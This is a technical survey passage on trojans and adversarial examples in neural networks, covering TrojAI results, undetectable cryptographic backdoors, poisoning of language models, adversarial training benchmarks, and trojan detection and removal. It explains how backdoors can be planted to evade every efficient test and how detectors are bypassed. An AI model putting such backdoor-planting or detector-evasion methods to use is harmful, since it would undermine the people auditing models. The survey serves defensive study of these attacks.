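The most direct comparison comes from TrojAI, a program run by the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA). In each round, research teams received a mixture of clean and trojaned models and had to identify the trojaned ones. The program's evaluators wanted to know whether clean models contain patches that behave like planted triggers, since such patches could cause false alarms and distort the scores. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes how the evaluators tested this on the Round 11 models.

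Those models classify traffic signs pasted onto background scenes in 256×256-pixel images. Their planted triggers were either polygons on the sign or Instagram filters. The evaluators focused on patches because the teams mostly used trigger inversion to look for polygons.

The researchers couldn't optimise a patch through the program that had generated the training images, because gradients can't pass through its trial-and-error placement of triggers or its added effects such as rain and fog. After working around this, they could produce images essentially identical to the training images and still compute a gradient for the patch. They then optimised each patch to make the model misclassify signs and give the same wrong label across images.

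| Position of the patch | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top right corner of the background | 48 pixels | 32 pixels | 16 pixels |
| On the sign | 50–75% of the sign | 35–50% | 5–15% |

The small patches on the sign matched the planted polygons. For each model and patch type, the evaluators ran the optimisation from five random starts, each with a randomly chosen sign category as the source.

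Large background patches nearly always fooled both clean and trojaned models, probably because the models treated the patch as the main sign. Small background patches typically had a median success rate below 20%. The trojaned models were slightly harder to fool on average, but with medium and small patches on the sign, only the trojaned models had a group of unusually successful patches.

The evaluators examined the small on-sign patches that worked more than 80% of the time on trojaned models. When the source category had a planted trigger, 73% of these patches made the model give the sign the same label as the trigger did, and most of the examples shown also looked like the trigger. When it had none, 18% produced a label that some planted trigger in the model also produced. One patch on a sign reproduced the effect of an Instagram filter. The patches came from an ordinary adversarial attack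 whose optimisation had no information about the trojans, so it rediscovered many of them by accident.

Next, the evaluators removed every patch that shared a source or target label with a planted trigger. The success rates on clean and trojaned models then looked much the same for all six types of patch, and no small on-sign patch exceeded 80%. Planted triggers worked almost 100% of the time. (The sentence that gives the 80% limit literally describes the patches that did overlap with a planted trigger. That contradicts the rest of the experiment, so a "not" has probably dropped out.)

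A further test showed that the patches didn't work just by covering part of the sign. The evaluators replaced the optimised patches with plain black ones, random noise, and a sign from outside the training categories. At the small size, noise and the unfamiliar sign almost always stayed below 10%. Black patches on the sign sometimes did better, but the optimised patches always did best.

Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are "effectively a different class of attack", and that natural vulnerabilities don't appear to have distorted the competition's scores. The evidence supports this for the models tested, but the 80% limit comes from one search with five starts per model, and a better attack might exceed it. The Round 11 models had also received varying amounts of adversarial training, which may have made patches harder to find.

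Some clean models have strong natural triggers. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found one patch that made an ordinary VGG16 network give the same wrong label to 93.8% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The patch covered 0.9% of the picture, compared with 4.6% for the planted trigger in their comparison. A buyer who relied on trigger size and success rate would have mistaken the clean model for the trojaned one.

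### Why the counts of natural triggers differ

Estimates of how many clean models have natural triggers range from almost none to all of them, largely because researchers count different things.

| Source | What counts | Clean models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Round 2 | One scanner reports a trigger of up to 900 pixels | 218 of 552 (39%) |
| Reese and colleagues, Round 2 | At least half of the teams misjudge the model | 2 of 72 (3%) |
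| Reese and colleagues, Rounds 1 and 3 to 10 | At least half of the teams misjudge the model | 4% to 14% per round |
| Reese and colleagues, Round 11 | At least half of the teams misjudge the model | 1 of 108 (1%) |
| Tao and colleagues | A search finds at least one trigger of any of several types | 56 of 56 |

The first two rows describe the same round. Liu and colleagues wrote that up to 40% of the 552 clean training models had natural backdoors hard to tell from planted ones, which matches the 218 false alarms ABS raised. ABS only had to find a trigger that moved images from one category to one other category, which is much easier than finding one that moves every image to the same label. The final report used the round's 72 clean test models and each team's best submission. Those submissions probably included ways to discard natural triggers, since ABS combined with EX-RAY led the Round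 2 leaderboard when Liu and colleagues wrote their paper.

A misjudged model does not necessarily contain a natural trigger. Reese and colleagues call such models "candidates" and say that finding any vulnerabilities in them would take further analysis. In Round 5, which used text classifiers, half of the 36 candidates had been trained on just one of the eleven datasets, a collection of grocery reviews. The dataset may have produced natural vulnerabilities, or the detectors may have performed poorly on models trained on it.

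Tao and colleagues define a natural backdoor most broadly, as any fixed transformation that makes an accurate model misclassify most images of at least one category without changing what a person sees in them. The transformation can be a patch, a filter, a warp or a change to the image's frequencies. They found 315 natural backdoors in 56 models downloaded from the internet, while scanners built for planted trojans found at most 65. The toaster patch also fits this definition, so "natural backdoor" here means a model's vulnerability to a universal adversarial attack.

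The table also shows a weakness of the patch experiment. The evaluators ran it on Round 11, where only one clean model in 108 had misled half of the teams, so it provides little evidence about Rounds 1 and 5, where the share was 14%.

The executive summary of the final report nevertheless gives natural trojans more weight than the experiment does. In it, Reese and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit natural trojans just like planted triggers, and that they blur the line between a flawed model and an attacked one. The summary's example is a model that always associates cows with grass, which is a different kind of weakness from an optimised patch. The report measures such shortcuts by how much one attribute of the picture raises the error rate within a single category:

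$$\mathbb{E}[M \mid Z = z,\, Y = y] - \mathbb{E}[M \mid Z = z',\, Y = y]$$

Here *M* is 1 when the model makes an error, *Y* is the true category, and *Z* is an attribute that changes from *z*′ to *z*. Suppose a model that labels aerial photographs has learned to associate playing fields with schools. If it mislabels 5% of military bases without a playing field and 45% of those with one, the score is 0.40. An army could exploit this by building a playing field on a base, without gradients or access to the model.

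### Trojans that no efficient test can find

Whether a trojan has to leave a findable trace depends on how the attacker plants it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a limit for attackers who can act only through the labels of the training data. There, the training procedure learns the rule that separates triggered inputs from ordinary ones. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too, so the attacker can't plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

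Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction of the rule improved together when the secret part of the rule was a single position in the text, but both stayed at chance when it was a cryptographically hard key. The result depends on the defender already having labelled examples of triggered inputs, which a buyer who only suspects a trojan doesn't have. It also concerns working out the rule, not detecting that a trojan exists.

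Attackers who supply the finished model have more freedom. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, such attackers can plant trojans that no efficient test detects.

One construction by Goldwasser and colleagues uses digital signatures to plant a trigger in any classifier. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The attacker treats one part of the input as a message and another part, such as the lowest bits of some values, as its signature. A checking circuit added to the classifier takes over the output whenever the signature is valid. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), no efficient algorithm without the key can find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers disagree,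 so trigger inversion can't find the trigger. However, the construction doesn't hide the checking circuit, so someone who inspects the weights might notice it.

Their other construction withstands inspection of the weights, for a particular kind of network with one hidden layer:

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi (g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

An honest trainer draws the numbers *g*<sub>i</sub> and *b*<sub>i</sub> at random, leaves them alone, and learns only the output weights *w*<sub>i</sub>. A dishonest one picks a secret vector *k* and draws each *g*<sub>i</sub> so that *g*<sub>i</sub> · *k* is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to any input then shifts every cosine by half a period:

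$$\cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot (x+k) + b_i)\big) \approx -\cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)$$

All the terms change sign, so the answer flips. The trigger *k* is a universal perturbation, but the attacker built the network around it instead of searching for it afterwards.

To anyone who doesn't know *k*, the weights look like ordinary random numbers. Distinguishing them from random numbers would require solving a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be hard and that much post-quantum cryptography relies on. The proof covers every efficient test, including trigger inversion. If gradient descent found smaller or more reliable triggers in trojaned networks than in clean ones, that difference could be used to tell the networks apart, which the proof rules out.

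Even specifying the training data and checking that the trainer ran the prescribed algorithm on it doesn't help the buyer unless the buyer also controls or verifies the random numbers. For the same reason, there are limits to what anyone can certify about adversarial examples. Suppose a training method of this kind guaranteed networks with no adversarial examples. A dishonest trainer could use it to produce a network in which every input has one, and no efficient test could tell that network from a robust one.

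The proof doesn't extend to the deep image classifiers in the experiments above, whose layers all change during training. A second version, for one-layer networks with the more common ReLU units, relies on a different hardness assumption and also leaves the first layer at its random starting values. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether either trojan can be made to survive further training. The cosine version's trigger is the same for every input, so anyone who obtains a triggered input and the original can subtract the original to get the trigger and use the trojan themselves. The signature version prevents this because each signature is valid for only one message.

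## How well do defences work, and does one defence cover both attacks?

The most successful defence against adversarial examples is to train on them. In adversarial training, the training program replaces each image with the worst altered version it can find within the budget. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, give the standard formula, a minimum over the weights of a maximum over the perturbations:

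$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i} \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta; x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

There is no formula for the inner maximum in a deep network, so the program approximates it with PGD. For each batch of images, the program attacks the current network, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Huang and colleagues use ten PGD steps on CIFAR-10, so each update takes about eleven forward and backward passes instead of one.

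For a linear classifier, the effect of the worst-case attack does have a formula. If the score is *w* · *x* and the correct label *y* is +1 or −1, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can lower the margin *y*(*w* · *x*) by up to ε‖*w*‖₁. Suppose an input value is higher by *m* on average in one class and lower by *m* in the other. Giving it a weight of size |*w*| adds |*w*|*m* to the average margin, but the attacker can take away |*w*|ε, so the value is worth using only if *m* is larger than ε. At a budget of 8/255, adversarial training drops a faint pattern of 2/255, like the one that distinguished cats from dogs in an earlier example, and keeps patterns with more contrast. Dropping the faint pattern lowers clean accuracy somewhat, because it helped on ordinary images.

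### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Researchers need a common test to compare defences, because a weak attack makes any defence look good. The usual choice is Croce and Hein's AutoAttack, which runs four of the attacks from earlier sections in sequence: Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, FAB, and the gradient-free Square Attack. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. AutoAttack can skip the remaining attacks on an image once one succeeds, so weak networks take fewer queries to test. In a comparison by Scionis and colleagues, the number of queries per image under ℓ∞ ranged from 192 for a network with no robustness to 6,691 for one of the strongest.

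RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs AutoAttack on published defences and records the lowest accuracy anyone has found with other attacks. Huang and colleagues note that the leaderboard excludes defences that make random choices or run an optimisation on each input, since adaptive attacks often break those. The table shows RobustBench's best CIFAR-10 entry from selected years at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

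| Year | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy | Extra training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | None |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% | Unlabelled images |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% | Additional images |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% | Additional images |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 50 million synthetic images |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 300 million synthetic images |

The 2018 entry is Mądry and colleagues' network. An ordinary network on the same leaderboard has 94.78% clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy. Adversarial training works, but the best network still fails on about a quarter of the images.

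### A record that didn't survive

The leaderboard also lists a higher figure, 75.28%, from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024). *MeanSparse* took adversarially trained networks and added a step after their activation functions. The step removes small variations of a feature around its average value, on the theory that adversarial perturbations depend on these variations more than correct answers do.

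A processing step that flattens small variations also flattens the gradient. Networks that used such a step lost their gains in robustness when researchers attacked them with Auto-PGD and BPDA, which replaces the step with a smooth substitute on the backward pass. The figures come from RobustBench's pages for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

| Network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known attack |
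|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, the modified network turned out slightly less robust than the original. Amini and colleagues also report an increase on ImageNet, from 59.56% to 62.12%, but they measured it only with AutoAttack, so the modified network may be less robust there too.

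AutoAttack can overestimate a defence's robustness by about seven percentage points. A network built on differential equations kept 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but adding perturbations computed on the ordinary network underneath lowered that to 64.20%.

### What robustness costs

Papers on robust networks usually compare them with other robust networks, which hides how much accuracy they lose. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 RobustBench entries with ordinary classifiers. The table shows the entry with the highest AutoAttack accuracy on each dataset. All three are MeanSparse networks. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

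| Dataset | Clean accuracy, robust network | AutoAttack accuracy | Clean accuracy, best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the robust network makes about 13 times as many errors on unaltered images as the best ordinary one (6.4% against 0.5%). Part of that gap comes from differences in architecture. When Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the average gap under ℓ∞ fell from 12.0 to 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and from 17.9 to 8.5 points on ImageNet.

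The newest RobustBench entry that Bunzel found dates from 2024, and the leaderboard doesn't include every strong network. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, for a network with a billion parameters trained on a billion images. Almost all the ImageNet networks in VanillaBench used no additional data, so the 71.0% figure reflects scale as well as method.

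Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 probably can't reach 100% at this budget, because some perturbations damage the picture itself. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the network with 73.71% robust accuracy. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, they showed people the altered images that the network got wrong, and people got many of them wrong too. The network's answers on those damaged images were hardly mistakes, so they argue for attacks that check whether an altered image is still valid.

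### Robust against which change?

A network can resist one kind of perturbation and fail against another. The table gives the lowest accuracy that Scionis and colleagues measured for four CIFAR-10 networks, at budgets of 8/255 under ℓ∞, 0.5 under ℓ2 and 12 under ℓ1.

| Norm used in training | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 66.5% | 62.7% | 7.8% |
| ℓ1 | 35.5% | 62.2% | 51.7% |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together | 35.5% | 58.9% | 40.3% |
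| ℓ0 | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.2% |

The network trained against ℓ0 changes was the most robust of 20 networks when the attacker could change only a few pixels, but it had no robustness under ℓ∞. Training against all three other norms gave a compromise rather than the best robustness under each.

Rankings also depend on the size of the budget. Scionis and colleagues re-ranked the networks at ten budgets. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 networks moved at least five places, and under ℓ∞ on ImageNet all ten moved at least two. Some of these changes don't matter in practice, because they occur at budgets far from any that a defender would choose. Under ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair that changed places at a budget above the standard one.

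The defence optimality index avoids picking a single budget by comparing whole curves of robust accuracy. For each image, it takes the largest distance that any network in the pool withstood, and uses these distances to draw the curve of an imaginary best network. A real network's score is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the imaginary one. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, one network trained against ℓ∞ had 70.3% accuracy and the network trained against three norms had 58.9%. Over all budgets, their scores were 59.5% and 60.4%, because the second network loses accuracy more slowly as the budget grows. Adding a network to the pool can change the scores of all the others.

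### Learning from diffusion models

The synthetic images used to set the recent CIFAR-10 records came from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and can generate new ones from pure noise. Adversarial training tends to overfit, so that robustness on unseen images falls even while the training loss improves. More training images delay this. With 1 million synthetic images, a WideResNet-28-10 reached a robust accuracy of 63.96%. With 20 million images and three times as many passes through the data, it reached 67.31%.

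Huang and colleagues also use what the diffusion model has learned internally. They give a lightly noised copy of each training image to a frozen diffusion model and record the outputs of one of its inner layers, *d*(*x*). The classifier sees the adversarial version of the image, and a small additional network *g* maps its own inner features *h* to the same space. Training then minimises

$$L_{\text{AT}} - \lambda \cos\big(g(h(x+\delta)),\, d(x)\big)$$

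so the classifier gets credit for features that resemble the diffusion model's even under attack. Both the diffusion model and *g* are needed only in training, so the finished classifier runs as fast as before.

| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy, before and after | Robust accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10, no synthetic images | 84.62%, 89.18% | 55.27%, 57.71% |
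| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10, 50 million synthetic images | 94.35%, 95.13% | 71.31%, 72.03% |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet, 4 million synthetic images | 74.40%, 76.30% | 54.34%, 56.42% |

The gains in robustness are small when synthetic images are already plentiful, but clean accuracy also rises, which is unusual for a change that improves robustness. Noise alone doesn't explain the benefit, because when Huang and colleagues instead took the target features from a network trained to classify noisy images, robust accuracy fell from 64.09% to 62.62%, lower than with no target features.

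### A guarantee from random noise

All these figures are upper bounds. Randomised smoothing gives a lower bound instead. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classify each copy, and return the most common answer. If that answer has probability *p*<sub>A</sub> and the runner-up has *p*<sub>B</sub>, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

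$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the smoothed answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, *p*<sub>A</sub> = 0.9 and *p*<sub>B</sub> = 0.1, the radius is 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst case. Among all classifiers that give the same answer for 90% of the noisy copies, a linear one loses that share fastest as the image moves. Its flat boundary lies 1.28 standard deviations from the image, a distance of 0.64 when σ is 0.5. Any other classifier does at least as well, so the guarantee requires no knowledge of the network. In practice, the defender estimates the probabilities from thousands of samples, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

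The guaranteed radii are small. An ℓ2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 photograph, shifts each value by about a third of one brightness level. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at that radius, and Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before classifying. Huang and colleagues note that certified defences are often slow to run or less robust than adversarial training when attacked.

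### AI agents as attackers

A defence that comes with no guarantee has to be tested with an attack designed for it. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can do it, using 51 working implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones written as teaching exercises. The agent gets the code and 1,000 images, and has to return versions of the images altered by no more than a set amount. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

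In March 2025, an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. (The counts in the paper differ slightly: six out of 51 would be 12%, and a caption gives nine.) Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real ones. Its progress through the real defences shows where it got stuck:

| Stage | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
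| Run the defended classifier | 31 |
| Obtain a gradient through it | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make a many-step attack work | 11 |

Twenty of the failures happened before gradients became relevant. The agents broke none of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that version doesn't have. When an obfuscated gradient pointed the wrong way, the agent never found the cause.

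By July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues had reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and that a combination of agents broke 37%. Models have improved a lot since then, so these figures almost certainly understate what agents can do now. Even these figures show that the claim from 2020 was too strong, although a model may have seen published attacks on some of the 51 defences in training.

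Even a perfect attacker wouldn't break every defence, because some are sound. Mądry and colleagues' network would narrowly survive if the test were keeping at least half of its clean accuracy, since its accuracy is 87.14% on clean inputs and 44.04% under AutoAttack.

### Does adversarial training stop trojans?

Adversarial training protects against some triggers. If no perturbation within the budget changes the network's label for an image, no trigger within that budget does either. A network with a true robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255 can therefore misclassify at most 26.29% of images when the trigger changes each pixel value by up to eight levels.

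Few triggers are that faint. A post-it can change a pixel by the full 255 levels, and a pattern blended in at 20% opacity can change one by 51. The protection also depends on true robust accuracy, which tests with gradient-based attacks can overestimate because these attacks can miss a trojan, as the hidden unit in an earlier example showed.

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that adversarial training can make networks more vulnerable to trojans with larger triggers, even as it makes them more robust to adversarial examples. They warn that a defender who tests for only one of these attacks may get a false sense of security.

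The linear classifier suggests why. Suppose an attacker has poisoned the training set with a trigger pixel that is white in the stamped images and black in all the others. Adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 makes the classifier stop using natural patterns fainter than 8/255, which removes some of the evidence about the true label that competes with the trigger. The trigger pixel changes by 255/255, so it keeps 97% of its effect even under the worst perturbation within the budget.

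Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, later found that the result depends on the kind and size of the perturbations used in training. Training on spatial adversarial examples, which move pixels instead of changing their brightness, gave notable protection against patch triggers, probably because a network can't learn to rely on a patch that the training attack keeps distorting. They also proposed training on a mixture of perturbations, which protected against several types of trojan. These results contradict a general trade-off, but they are consistent with Weng and colleagues' results for the usual small changes in brightness.

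*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) changes the inner attack in min-max training. The training program creates poisoned images as it runs and adds them to the batches, so the network learns to ignore poison. This kind of training can also be used against trojans, but the defender has to simulate the right attack.

Adversarial training may also make trojans harder to detect. In TrojAI, Reese and colleagues found that the clean models that detectors misjudged tended to have had stronger adversarial training. This may be because a robust network responds to bold patterns that resemble its categories, so trigger inversion returns something that looks like a planted trigger. But this is a correlation, and the detectors may instead have had trouble with less familiar models.

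### Guarantees against poisoned data

Randomised smoothing works on any classifier, including one with a trojan, but its guarantee covers a trigger only if the trigger's ℓ2 length is within the radius. The small white sticker from the first section has an ℓ2 length of 8.66, more than 13 times the radius of 0.64 in the example above.

A guarantee against trojans has to assume a different limit. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) assumes one on the number of poisoned images. The method splits the training set into separate parts, trains one network on each, and combines their answers by vote. A poisoned image enters only one part, so it can change only one vote. If 60 of 100 networks answer "stop" and 40 answer "speed limit", an attacker must switch at least ten votes to produce a tie, so nine poisoned images can't change the answer, whatever the trigger looks like.

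Levine and Feizi could guarantee that adding nine images to the training set would not change the classifier's answer for at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images. The clean-label attack in *Narcissus* used about 25, so realistic attacks exceed the guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't apply when the attacker supplies the finished model. It doesn't cover adversarial examples either, because they can fool all of the defence's networks at once without poisoning any of them.

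### Can one detector catch both?

A defender can try to detect altered inputs as they arrive instead of making the classifier robust. In *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) adapted four detectors of adversarial examples to look for images containing a trojan trigger. The adapted detectors caught these images more accurately than they caught adversarial examples. These detectors measure unusual activity inside the network, which both kinds of input produce.

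A minimum-norm adversarial example lies just past the decision boundary, so a little noise often restores the correct label. A triggered image usually lies much further past the boundary. In the linear classifier with a trojan, the trigger moved the score from +0.6 to −1.4, while random noise of 8/255 typically moves it by less than 0.1. A detector that flags images whose label changes under a little noise would therefore catch the adversarial example but miss the triggered image.

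STRIP (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends the input with other pictures and flags it if the classifier's answer hardly ever changes, because a strong trigger still determines the answer after blending. With the threshold set to reject 1% of clean images, it missed fewer than 1% of triggered ones. It would miss a fragile adversarial example, because blending would change the answer.

An attacker who plants a trojan can also train the network to evade detectors. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, added a term to the training loss that makes the network's internal activations on triggered images resemble those on clean ones. An attacker using adversarial examples can't change the network, and can only search for inputs that produce normal-looking activations.

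### A trojan planted as a trap

*Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2019) uses a trojan as a defence against adversarial examples. The defender plants a trojan, called a trapdoor, in their own classifier. The trapdoor provides an easy route to a wrong label, so a gradient attack tends to produce images that activate it. The TrojAI evaluators saw the same effect when they optimised patches and recovered planted triggers.

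The defence works as follows:

1. Choose a pattern τ for each label to protect, and train the network to give that label to images with the pattern.
2. Record the average output of an inner layer on such images, *s* = 𝔼[*h*(*x* + τ)].
3. For each new input *x*′, compute the cosine between *h*(*x*′) and *s*.
4. Reject the input if the cosine is above a threshold, which the defender sets from the results on clean images.

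Shan and colleagues reported that this defence detected several strong attacks, including PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, with high accuracy and little effect on ordinary classification. Those attacks were not designed to evade the detector.

Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, designed an attack that reduced the detection rate of the basic honeypot defence to zero with perturbations no larger than before. The detector's AUC, the probability that it rates a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random clean image, fell to 0.02. Guessing would give 0.5, so the detector usually rated the adversarial examples as less suspicious than clean images. Shan and colleagues changed the defence in response before publishing the final version.

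Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) then broke trapdoors and three other detectors with orthogonal projected gradient descent. An attack with two goals, fooling the classifier and avoiding the detector, often makes progress on one at the expense of the other. If *g*<sub>c</sub> is the gradient for the classifier and *g*<sub>d</sub> the gradient for the detector, their attack moves along

$$g_c - \frac{g_c \cdot g_d}{\|g_d\|_2^2}\, g_d$$

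which leaves the detector's score unchanged to first order. With gradients of (3, 1) and (0, 1), for example, the step follows (3, 0). The attack reduced the accuracy of all four defences to 0% without a single detection.

A trapdoor is a real trojan with a trigger, so if a buyer scans the model, a tool such as Neural Cleanse might flag it even though the maker added the trapdoor only to protect the model.

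### Removing a trojan

A defender who suspects a trojan can try to remove it without retraining the network from scratch. Most removal methods need a small set of clean images. This approach doesn't work for adversarial examples, because no separate part of the network causes them.

Fine-pruning (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) targets neurons that are inactive on ordinary inputs, because trojans often use them. The defender runs clean images through the network, deletes the least active neurons, and retrains the remaining network on clean images. Pruning would quickly delete the hidden unit in the earlier example, which activates only when four pixels are white. Retraining matters because an attacker who expects pruning can move the trojan into neurons that the network needs. In the best cases, fine-pruning reduced the attack success rate to 0% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points.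 On traffic signs, the trigger still worked 29% of the time, down from 99%.

Unlearning, as tested with Neural Cleanse, uses the trigger recovered by inversion. The defender adds this trigger to a fifth of a small clean sample, keeps the correct labels and trains the network for one pass. This cut the attack success rate below 6.7% on every network tested and lowered clean accuracy by at most 3.6 points.

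Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava's method, ConFoc, needs no estimate of the trigger. It retrains the network on copies of clean images with altered colours and textures, so that it has to rely on shapes. The attack success rate fell below 1% in all their tests, and clean accuracy stayed the same or improved. The tests covered trojans that mostly met the four conditions discussed earlier.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, describe removal as a min-max problem:

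$$\min_{\theta} \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta; x_i+\delta, y_i)$$

This is adversarial training, except that the attacker has to use the same δ on every image. That makes the inner attack weaker, so the defender can use a perturbation budget large enough to include a real trigger without ruining accuracy on clean images. The algorithm still worked with only 100 clean images. Of the defences here, it comes closest to covering both attacks, since the perturbation it trains against could be a planted trigger or a natural one. However, it doesn't protect against perturbations computed for a single image.

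All the success rates above come from researchers who had the attacker's trigger and could test whether it still worked. A real defender doesn't have it, and a low success rate for one recovered trigger is weak evidence about other patterns that may activate the same trojan. In TrojAI's final report, Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains unsolved.
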